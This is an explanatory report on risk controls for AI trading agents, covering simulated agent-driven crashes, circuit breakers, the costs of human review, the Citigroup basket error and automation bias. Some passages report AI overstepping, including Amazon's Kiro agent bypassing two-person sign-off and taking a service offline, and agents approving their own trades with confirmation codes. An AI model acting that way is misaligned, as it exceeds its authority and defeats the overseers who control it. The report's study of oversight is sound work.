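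The market contained a single share with a constant true value of $100. Selling pushed its price down, and "value traders" bought whenever it was too cheap. For each dollar below $100, they bought 80 shares a second. Under steady selling, the price therefore settles where the value traders buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

An ordinary seller who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, for which the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation produced a fall of 2.6 per cent. A group of 400 agents also holds 120,000 shares, but if they all decide to sell, they do so within four minutes, at 500 shares a second, for which the formula gives $6.25. The simulated fall was larger because each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and the market became easier to move as prices swung more widely.

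Wang and Saxena tested three shocks: a false headline about the company, an ordinary sale of 120,000 shares, and a larger sale modelled on the May 2010 crash. They ran each setting 50 times. The table gives the average deepest fall, in per cent, for agents based on DeepSeek's model, one of those tested.

| Setting | False headline | Ordinary sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
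| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| 400 agents, exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| 400 agents, loss and position limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, freeze and limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pause was a version of Limit Up-Limit Down with a 5 per cent band. It was not triggered in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes. The average price fell during that time, and the band moved down with it. The band still reduced the fall slightly because trades could not take place outside it.

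The order freeze worked much better, largely because it was far more sensitive. It blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell within a minute by more than three times its usual variation in a calm market. With the simulation's background noise, that was a fall of less than 0.25 per cent. Like the freeze, the loss and position limits needed no answer from a language model. They capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent.

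In the runs above, an agent that reached its loss limit stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3 per cent threshold, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, so they sold too.

The simulation cannot show how likely such a crash is in a real market. Its 400 agents all held the same thinly traded share, and the value traders never ran out of money or became unwilling to trade. When the agents made decisions at varying intervals of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in only 13 per cent of runs, rather than in every run. In a market five times deeper, Wang and Saxena needed about 1,500 agents to produce the same crash reliably. The results are better evidence for comparing the controls than for predicting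 losses, since the freeze and limits kept the fall close to what it was without agents in all 15 variations of the market they tested.

### When a halt makes a fall worse

Critics of circuit breakers argue that a halt can worsen the fall it is supposed to contain. Traders who see a price approaching a limit may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, which is called the magnet effect. Halts can also drain liquidity. If the firms that normally stand ready to buy all switch off their systems at once, sellers have nobody to trade with.

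China's experience in January 2016 fits the first argument. Its new market-wide breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. With only two percentage points between the pause and the closure, traders had good reason to sell quickly once trading resumed. But the market was already falling, so the episode doesn't show how much of the selling the breaker caused. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, which should give traders less incentive to rush.

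The crash of May 6, 2010 supports the second argument. The official report found that many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved sharply, and that some of them then withdrew from the market. Yet prices steadied just after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. A plausible explanation is that when individual firms pause, buyers leave while others keep selling, whereas an exchange pause stops both sides and gives buyers time to return.

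Wang and Saxena's simulation cannot show whether halts have a magnet effect, because none of its traders reacted to an approaching halt. It does estimate false alarms: in an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. The Gemini agents were stopped more often because their own purchases moved the price more. Loosening the threshold from three to five times the usual variation reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The halts also did not trap investors after genuine bad news. When the share's true value fell by 8 per cent, agents without controls pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value. With the freeze and limits, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

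The magnet effect is a weaker objection to a firm's internal limits than to an exchange's, because outsiders do not know the firm's limits. The firm's own traders do know them, and one who is close to a daily loss limit may rush to trade before reaching it. The liquidity argument applies most to firms that many others rely on to buy and sell. These firms can reduce the damage by stopping as little of their trading as possible. ESMA describes suspending an algorithm for a single instrument, market or client before shutting it down entirely, and RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading.

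These costs are a reason to set limits carefully, but they would hardly have justified keeping Knight's router connected. The router normally handled about 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Disconnecting it would have delayed customers' orders, but leaving it connected cost the firm an average of $10 million a minute.

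## Setting the threshold for human review

Some faults lose money so quickly that only an automatic stop can contain them. A firm can send a human reviewer the doubtful decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as an unusually large hedge or an order priced well away from the last trade. Most of these will turn out to be sound, and delaying a sound order can also cost money.

### When a review pays for itself

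Five quantities determine whether a decision is worth reviewing:

- p is the chance that the decision is wrong.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches the error in time.
- L is the loss if a wrong decision stands.
- c is the cost of the review.
- d is the cost of delaying a sound decision.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the firm always pays c. If the decision is wrong, the reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss from errors falls to p × (1 − q) × L. If the decision is sound, the firm pays for the delay, which adds (1 − p) × d on average. A review is therefore cheaper than no review when:

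c + p × (1 − q) × L + (1 − p) × d < p × L

Collecting the terms in L on one side gives the rule:

review when p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × d

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose a hedging order has a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong and would lose €500,000 if it were. A review costs €40, and delaying a sound order costs €300. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, a review prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 0.6 × €500,000 = €600. This is more than its average cost of €40 + 0.998 × €300, or about €339. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of errors, a review prevents an average loss of €300, which is less than its cost. The break-even catch rate is about 34 per cent.

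Delay accounts for most of the cost in this example. If the order could wait at no cost, even the weaker reviewer would be worth €40. This was roughly the case for AllPath's overnight changes to its trading rules. Zhang found that human approval delayed them until the next morning, which was acceptable for changes to the reasoning behind a holding but would not be for a hedge in a fast market.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a study of when language models hand decisions to people, gives a simpler rule. If the reviewer is always right and delay costs nothing, an AI system should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. With the figures above, it should hand over any order with more than a 0.008 per cent chance of being wrong. Allowing for a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and a delay that costs €300 raises this threshold to about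 0.11 per cent, 14 times as high. A firm that ignores both the errors reviewers miss and the cost of delay would therefore send its staff far too many orders.

The rule above does not account for reviewers rejecting good orders. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a junior AI agent can hand its task to a stronger one, which starts afresh and is right with probability q. If the junior agent has finished its work, it should hand over only when its own chance of being right is below q minus the ratio of the handover cost to L. With q at 0.6, that threshold is just under 60 per cent, so an order with a 99.8 per cent chance of being right should never go to review. A firm should therefore measure how often its reviewers reject good orders and add the cost of those rejections to the right side of the rule.

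L can be hard to estimate. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems that use language models. Only 3 required a person to approve every order, while 17 could trade without any mandatory human step. Two brokers' products required approval every time and still allowed trades with unlimited potential losses, such as selling call options without owning the shares. Approval limits how often an agent acts, but a firm needs a hard block to limit the loss on an order that the reviewer wrongly approves.

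### Nine faults among 1,009 flags

Faulty orders are rare, so even a good detector's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm sends 100,000 orders a day, of which 10 are faulty, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the faulty orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Each day it would flag 9 faulty orders and about 1,000 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
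| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Reviewing the 1,009 flags at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real fault.

The detector is still useful, because a flagged order has a 0.9 per cent chance of being faulty, compared with 0.01 per cent for an average order. With q at 0.6 and the costs from the earlier example, reviewing an average order is worth the cost only if the order could lose more than about €5.7 million. For a flagged order, the threshold is about €63,000. The firm could therefore let through flagged orders with smaller potential losses and just record them.

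The firm should also decide what happens to flags that nobody reviews in time. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, models review as a queue with deadlines, in which a payment goes through if no analyst checks it in time. One reviewer at the trading firm could check 240 flags in eight hours and would see about two of the nine faults. If the other flagged orders went through, q would be 0.24, even if the reviewer recognised every fault.

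Adding flags can lower q further if reviewers tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, ran simulations that assumed people become less accurate as their workload grows. Dividing cases between people and AI gave better results than giving every case to either. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, made a similar assumption and found that more of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to a person than when about two-thirds were.

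The firm would gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching the tenth fault. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of sound orders instead of 1 per cent, there would be about 109 flags, which one person could review in under four hours.

Setting the threshold requires an estimate of how often orders are wrong, and staff cannot get one by checking only flagged orders. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes automating a type of case when randomised audits support it, and otherwise leaving it with analysts. A trading firm could do the same. If it checks 3,000 randomly chosen orders and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 orders with no errors.

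### Eight kinds of trigger

A detector usually combines several triggers. The settings below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An order worth more than €2 million | A large order already split into small ones |
| Price deviation | A price more than 2 per cent from the last trade | A fairly priced sale that should have been a purchase |
| Position | A holding above 80 per cent of its limit | An error in the record of the holding |
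| Drawdown | An account 5 per cent below its highest value | A fault that is making money |
| Message rate | Twice the usual number of orders a minute | A single large mistake |
| Disagreement with a second model | Two estimates of delta more than 0.02 apart | An error that both models share |
| Missing or stale data | No new price for 30 seconds | A new price that is wrong |
| New type of action | An agent's first option trade | A familiar trade made for a bad reason |

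These triggers correspond to different parts of the review rule. A large order or position raises L, while a strange price, a stale feed or a disagreement between models raises p. A drawdown or a burst of messages suggests something may already be going wrong. A new type of action is a reason for review because the firm has no past results from which to estimate p.

A firm can combine triggers by sending a decision to a person when any one of them is met. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests escalating when the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. The last two conditions still work if the estimate of success is wrong. But most trades are hard to reverse, so a trading firm would have to interpret "irreversible" narrowly, perhaps counting only trades it could not undo without moving the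 price.

A trigger can also change how much freedom an agent has. AllPath's nightly review could change trading rules without Zhang's approval only while the account stayed within a set fraction of its highest value. After a larger fall, each change would have needed that approval again. The account never fell that far, so this safeguard remains untested.

### Soft blocks

ESMA strongly recommends supplementing the mandatory hard blocks with soft blocks that use the same kinds of limit at lower thresholds. For example, a bank might have a hard block on orders above 100,000 shares and a soft block at 60,000. An order for 80,000 shares would then alert the trader and the staff who monitor trading before it went to the market.

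ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. A trader who meant to buy 8,000 shares but typed 80,000 may notice the mistake when retyping the quantity. One click is too easy. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader dismissed a pop-up listing 711 warnings.

Several soft blocks firing together should alert monitoring staff to look for unusual activity. If five traders get price warnings on the same share within a minute, the most likely cause may be a bad price feed, which each trader might not recognise alone. ESMA also expects firms to have written procedures for blocks that fire repeatedly.

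Active input is harder to enforce with a trading agent, because the software can retype a quantity too. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* describes a related weakness at the US broker tastytrade, where an agent can request a trial run of an order, receive a confirmation code and then use that code without human involvement. Confirmation should require a login or device that the agent cannot use.

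### Errors too small to trip a limit

The triggers above look at one order or one moment, so they can miss a small error that recurs every day. A cumulative sum test, long used in factories to detect machines drifting out of adjustment, adds up small errors until they are large enough to investigate:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the error at the latest check, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a chosen level, h. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good days does not hide a fault that starts later.

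Suppose the bank with the 10,000-share hedging tolerance has its risk department recalculate the hedge each day with a separate model. The error is the number of shares the bank holds beyond the recalculated figure. The bank sets k at 1,500 shares and h at 8,000. From day 3, a slightly wrong volatility estimate makes the hedge about 3,000 shares too large.

| Day | Error, x(t) | x(t) − k | Running total, S(t) |
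|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | −700 | 0 |
| 2 | −1,200 | −2,700 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 8 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 9,500 |

The alarm goes off on day 8, although the error has never exceeded 4,000 shares. An excess of 3,000 shares might not matter much on its own. But if the bank used the same volatility estimate for 50 similar hedges, it would hold 150,000 shares it did not need.

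A common choice for k is half the shift the firm wants to detect, which here gives 1,500 for a shift of 3,000. Lowering h to 5,000 would have raised the alarm on day 6, but it would also cause more false alarms. The bank needs a second sum, with the signs reversed, to detect a hedge that is too small.

The test's reliability depends on the independent measurement. If both models used the same faulty volatility estimate, the error would appear to be zero every day. If the firm recalibrates a model often, staff should compare its output with that of the last tested version, rather than yesterday's, because small changes can add up.

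### A language model's stated confidence

A firm could also ask a trading agent how confident it is in each decision and send those below, say, 90 per cent to a human reviewer. *GLiDE* (2026) cites work by Chow from 1970 for this kind of rule and distinguishes it from training a model to answer "I don't know". The firm can change the threshold at any time, whereas how readily the model abstains depends on its training.

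*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's stated confidence already often determines the size of its position. An overconfident agent could therefore take a larger position and also avoid review. In Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, stated confidence did not track performance. *FinAbstain* (2026) proposes a forecasting system that declines to predict when its evidence is weak, but the published results are simulated, so they do not show whether abstaining would make money.

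Tests outside trading have mostly found overconfidence:

- Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from a prediction market. Their average confidence ranged from 74 to 82 per cent, but they were right 64 to 69 per cent of the time. Only eight of the questions were in the financial category.
- Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to review finished attempts at 100 software tasks. They put the average chance of success at 61 to 77 per cent, when the true rates were 22 to 35 per cent.
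- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometry. It gave itself a 62 per cent chance on average and succeeded on 10 per cent. The model had chosen problems it expected to have at least an even chance of solving, which probably widened the gap.

Some models may be getting less overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on coding tasks, but the more capable Claude models did so less than the weaker ones. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

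A firm can correct for a model that is consistently overconfident. If orders the model rates at 90 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, the firm can treat 90 as 70. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this correction using questions set aside for the purpose, then chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate of the answers that pass. Such a guarantee could fail if the market differs from the one that supplied the data.

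Correcting confidence scores does not help if a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, because no threshold can then separate them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six leading models answered questions about a fictional set of financial documents. When the useful documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, the models were right 68 to 81 per cent of the time, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

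AUROC measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the software study by Kaddour and colleagues, the models reviewing finished work scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Drops in confidence during the task were no more useful, because they were similar in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed.

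Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs worked better than asking whether the work was correct. The share of failed attempts that the model rated at least 70 per cent likely to succeed fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

A second model can also help if the firm doesn't rely only on that model's stated opinion. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had one model score another's proposed actions using the probabilities the scoring model assigned to words internally. On 139 difficult coding problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the proposing model's stated confidence. Across five easier sets of tasks, the average advantage was only about 0.02. Asking the proposing model the same question several times helped little with the most consistent models, which repeated the same action 94 to 96 per cent of the time.

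The method has two drawbacks for trading. Its reported gains in accuracy came from sending half of all actions to people, which would mean 50,000 reviews a day at the firm in the earlier example. It also failed on a test where most errors were omissions. If a hedging agent never proposes a necessary trade, the second model has nothing to score.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a decision is sound. In the software study, the three models predicted before the work began whether an attempt at each task would succeed. They agreed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

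A model may not hand over decisions when the firm would want it to, even if it is told how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the likely accuracy of their predictions, then asked them whether to act or hand over the decision. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly handing over to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53 per cent, and GPT-5-nano at 91 per cent. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100 per cent, meaning that they would usually hand over even when a prediction was certain to be right. A firm that replaced one model with another could therefore change its review workload unintentionally.

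Training a small model to compare the expected costs helped considerably. It made the right choice almost every time when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure, but only about 84 per cent of the time when they did not. This suggests that a model can apply the review rule reliably if p comes from elsewhere. A firm should therefore estimate p from its own records and apply the threshold outside the model. Low model confidence may justify an extra review if those records show that it predicts errors, but high confidence should not exempt an order from the other triggers.

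### Limits for calm and stressed markets

A trigger that works in calm markets may send reviewers far too many orders in a crisis. Suppose the gap between an order's price and the last trade normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, which rises to 2 per cent in a crisis. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a 2 per cent trigger flags about 6 of every 100,000 sound orders in calm markets and about 32,000 in a crisis. Extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve implies, so the calm-market figure is probably too low.

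Firms should test triggers on data from past crises and compare the number of flags with the number their staff can review. If there are too many, one remedy is to set the trigger as a multiple of current volatility. A trigger of four standard deviations would be 2 per cent on a calm day, when the standard deviation is 0.5 per cent, and 8 per cent on a stressed day, when it is 2 per cent. But this loosens the trigger just as mistakes become more expensive, so firms should also keep fixed caps on order size and position.

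ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure how their own orders affect prices during the day and adjust limits accordingly. It also expects firms to retest the controls after a major change in market conditions.

A limit also needs a separate level for returning to normal. If an agent loses its freedom to trade when its account falls 5 per cent below its peak and regains it as soon as the loss is 4.9 per cent, it may switch back and forth repeatedly. For an account that peaked at €10 million, the firm could set the limit at €9.5 million and allow a reset only above €9.7 million. AllPath is stricter, because only a person can reset its drawdown limit.

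### Who may change a limit

ESMA expects trading, risk management and compliance to set pre-trade controls together, with support from IT. Traders know which orders are normal, but they benefit from looser limits. Ideally, risk and compliance staff help set soft blocks too. If a firm leaves soft blocks to its traders, it should train them to choose suitable levels.

The same approval should cover any setting that turns a limit off. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) describe four trading agents run by their company, Hygentra. A configuration flag disabled the trading engine's automatic stop-losses from August 13 to 25. Schwab-mcp, one of the options-trading tools in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, has a command-line option that removes the human approval step.

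A firm gains little from requiring three departments to approve raising a drawdown limit from 5 to 6 per cent if one engineer can switch the limit off. For each change, it should record the old value, the new value, the reason and who approved it. Temporary changes should expire automatically, so that a limit relaxed for one afternoon is back in force the next morning.

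## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human review is worth doing only if reviewers have a good enough chance of catching an error in time. That chance depends on when they see a decision, what their screens show, and whether they can stop the trade.

### Before, during and after a trade

A person can approve an action before it happens, supervise the system while it runs, or review the results afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes people in, on and over the loop.

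| | Approval before an action | Supervision during it | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The order has to wait, and a hedge may allow only minutes | Seconds or minutes, while losses may be growing | Hours to weeks, while any bad rule stays in force |
| Information | The exact order, its total size and its purpose | Live positions and alerts, with the largest first | A full record of orders, overrides and changes |
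| Authority | To refuse the order | To stop trading without asking anyone | To change limits, rules and software |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining types of human review according to the stakes, with a person approving each action above a certain value. Nobody can approve every step of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. A firm might therefore have a trader approve an agent's largest hedges, a monitoring desk watch its total position, and a risk manager review its trades each week.

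Reviewers' formal authority is of little use if the system can get around them. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### The $444 billion basket at Citigroup

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for the dollar amount. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

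The trader checked the order's value before continuing, using a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and moved on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override them without scrolling down. One soft block applied to any basket above $100 million, but a price needed to calculate the total was missing, so the warning at the bottom of the list stated only that the total was unavailable.

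The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window, which showed that the remaining 291 were worth about $196 billion, almost 3,400 times the intended sale.

The long list of warnings cannot explain that second click, because the second window was short and showed the correct total. Habit may partly explain it. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a warning window and missed a real fault. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that the window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

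| What happened to the basket | Orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| An algorithm began to sell the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended most of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
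| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm had sold so little mainly because it was spreading the sales over the day. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### What the monitoring staff saw

Within six seconds of the algorithm starting, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. The team that usually watched this screen was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that normally monitored orders from outside clients.

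The person covering did not escalate the alerts, although the screen linked them to a single trader. As prices fell, the desk answered clients' questions, called Citigroup's trading desks and searched the news for a cause. It did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders, and learned of the connection from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the sale.

A second team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

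The trader found the mistake by checking the desk's overall risk at 9:07. The client's trade should have left the desk with a positive exposure of about $1.075 billion, but the system showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had been selling for almost 14 minutes, and for more than ten of those nobody at Citigroup knew anything was wrong with the order.

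Citigroup had built alerts and assigned people to watch them, whereas the emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored were never meant as alerts.

### Why the regulators fined Citigroup

The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. When it announced its part of the fine, the FCA (2024) singled out the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London had a hard block on individual orders, but its limit of $2 billion per order was too high to be effective.

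The regulators also criticised the warning window and the monitoring. The monitoring desk was understaffed, with one position vacant for a year. The PRA added that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

Reviewers should have found several of these weaknesses before 2022. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, staff raised the price move that would suspend orders in a stock from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident. That August, internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

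Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion and lowered the limit on individual orders to $250 million. These limits would stop a repeat of the $444 billion mistake. But the basket limit would not stop a trader who types an extra zero and turns a $58 million basket into a $580 million one. Unless an individual order within the basket exceeded $250 million, the firm would still depend on someone paying attention to a soft block.

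### AllPath with and without approval

AllPath allows a rare comparison between approving rule changes in advance and reviewing them afterwards, because Zhang at first approved or rejected the agent's nightly proposals by hand and later let them take effect automatically.

| | With approval, August 11–27, 2026 | Without approval, until October 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
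| Time until a decision or change | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes |
| Rejected by Zhang beforehand | 2 | Not applicable |
| Rejected by the software's checks | 0 | 0 |
| Removed by Zhang afterwards | Not reported | 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added |

The slowest of the six decisions took almost 81 hours because it ran over a weekend. Zhang rejected two proposals, both made after a chip company's shares had risen. Under its rules, the agent could buy only after a fall, so it proposed buying near the new, higher price instead. Zhang thought the rally was part of a cycle and preferred to wait for the price to fall. Both proposals passed every software check because Zhang and the agent disagreed about the market.

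In the second period, Zhang removed the 11 rules a median of eight days after the agent added them. Four of the 11 were the same rule for exiting option positions, which the agent added to four strategies at once. The 11 removals therefore represent at most eight separate judgments.

Requiring approval in advance held up good changes for hours, while reviewing changes afterwards left unwanted ones in force for days. An eight-day wait for review may be acceptable for a rule that rarely triggers, but a rule that trades every morning could do a lot of damage in that time.

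A high approval rate can be hard to interpret. During the second period, Zhang still had to approve changes that came through the agent's chat window. Zhang accepted 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced three others. Zhang had probably asked for many of those changes, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean Zhang was rubber-stamping them.

The comparison has serious limits. Zhang was both operator and author, and recorded the reasons for the two rejections from memory weeks later. AllPath traded without real money. The periods ran one after the other, and the market and the kinds of proposal changed between them. Zhang did not report the account's returns, so nobody can tell whether the rejections and removals improved them. The results show that a person may object to changes that pass every software check, but they do not show that approval in advance made AllPath safer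 or more profitable.

### How far people follow AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. Recent experiments have measured related behaviour in finance, office tasks and medicine.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each person either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI model. Afterwards, 81 per cent of participants revised their choices. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 50 percentage points more into shares than the other, the final portfolios would have differed by about 18 points. Including a short rationale had no detectable effect.

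Neither recommendation was clearly wrong, so the pension experiment measured how much the recommendations influenced people, not whether people caught errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

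The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third also let it read private messages.

Another 35 participants set standing rules for whether the assistant could always take a type of action, never take it, or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yet their sense of control did not differ reliably from that of the other groups. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan put all the later recruits in the standing-rules group. Still, a firm should not take reviewers' confidence in their control as evidence that they have it.

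Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments made with AI support, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgment because the AI's advice was wrong. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make their errors larger when they did.

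Automation bias may be weaker when people are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on realistic tasks from their field. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

Professionals can also ignore advice that would help them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources staff in Germany and Italy in 2023. The participants chose one applicant from each pair for a loan or a job, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants performed. About two-thirds of the participants saw recommendations from an AI system.

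Most reviewers would have earned more by always following the AI. But when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They were also no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that discriminated by gender and nationality.

On a trading desk, a reviewer who rejects more orders is therefore not necessarily better. None of these experiments tested traders on live orders, so their percentages don't measure how many faulty orders a desk's reviewers would stop or how many sound ones they would reject.

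### Too many alarms

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less carefully because they receive too many alarms, most of them false. Much of the evidence comes from records of people at work rather than from controlled experiments.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or roughly two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49 per cent were correct detections of activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because the detections were already correct. A trading firm has the same problem when it flags unusually large orders that clients really did request.

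*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. A trading firm could easily track this share, and a rise would be an early sign that the desk cannot keep up.

People may also deal with too many approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the requests were uninformative, for instance showing a command but not what it would do to the files.

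*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish a job, rather than growing trust. If a reviewer has approved an agent's last 200 orders, a trading firm should therefore check a sample of them to see whether the approvals were right before it raises the agent's limits.

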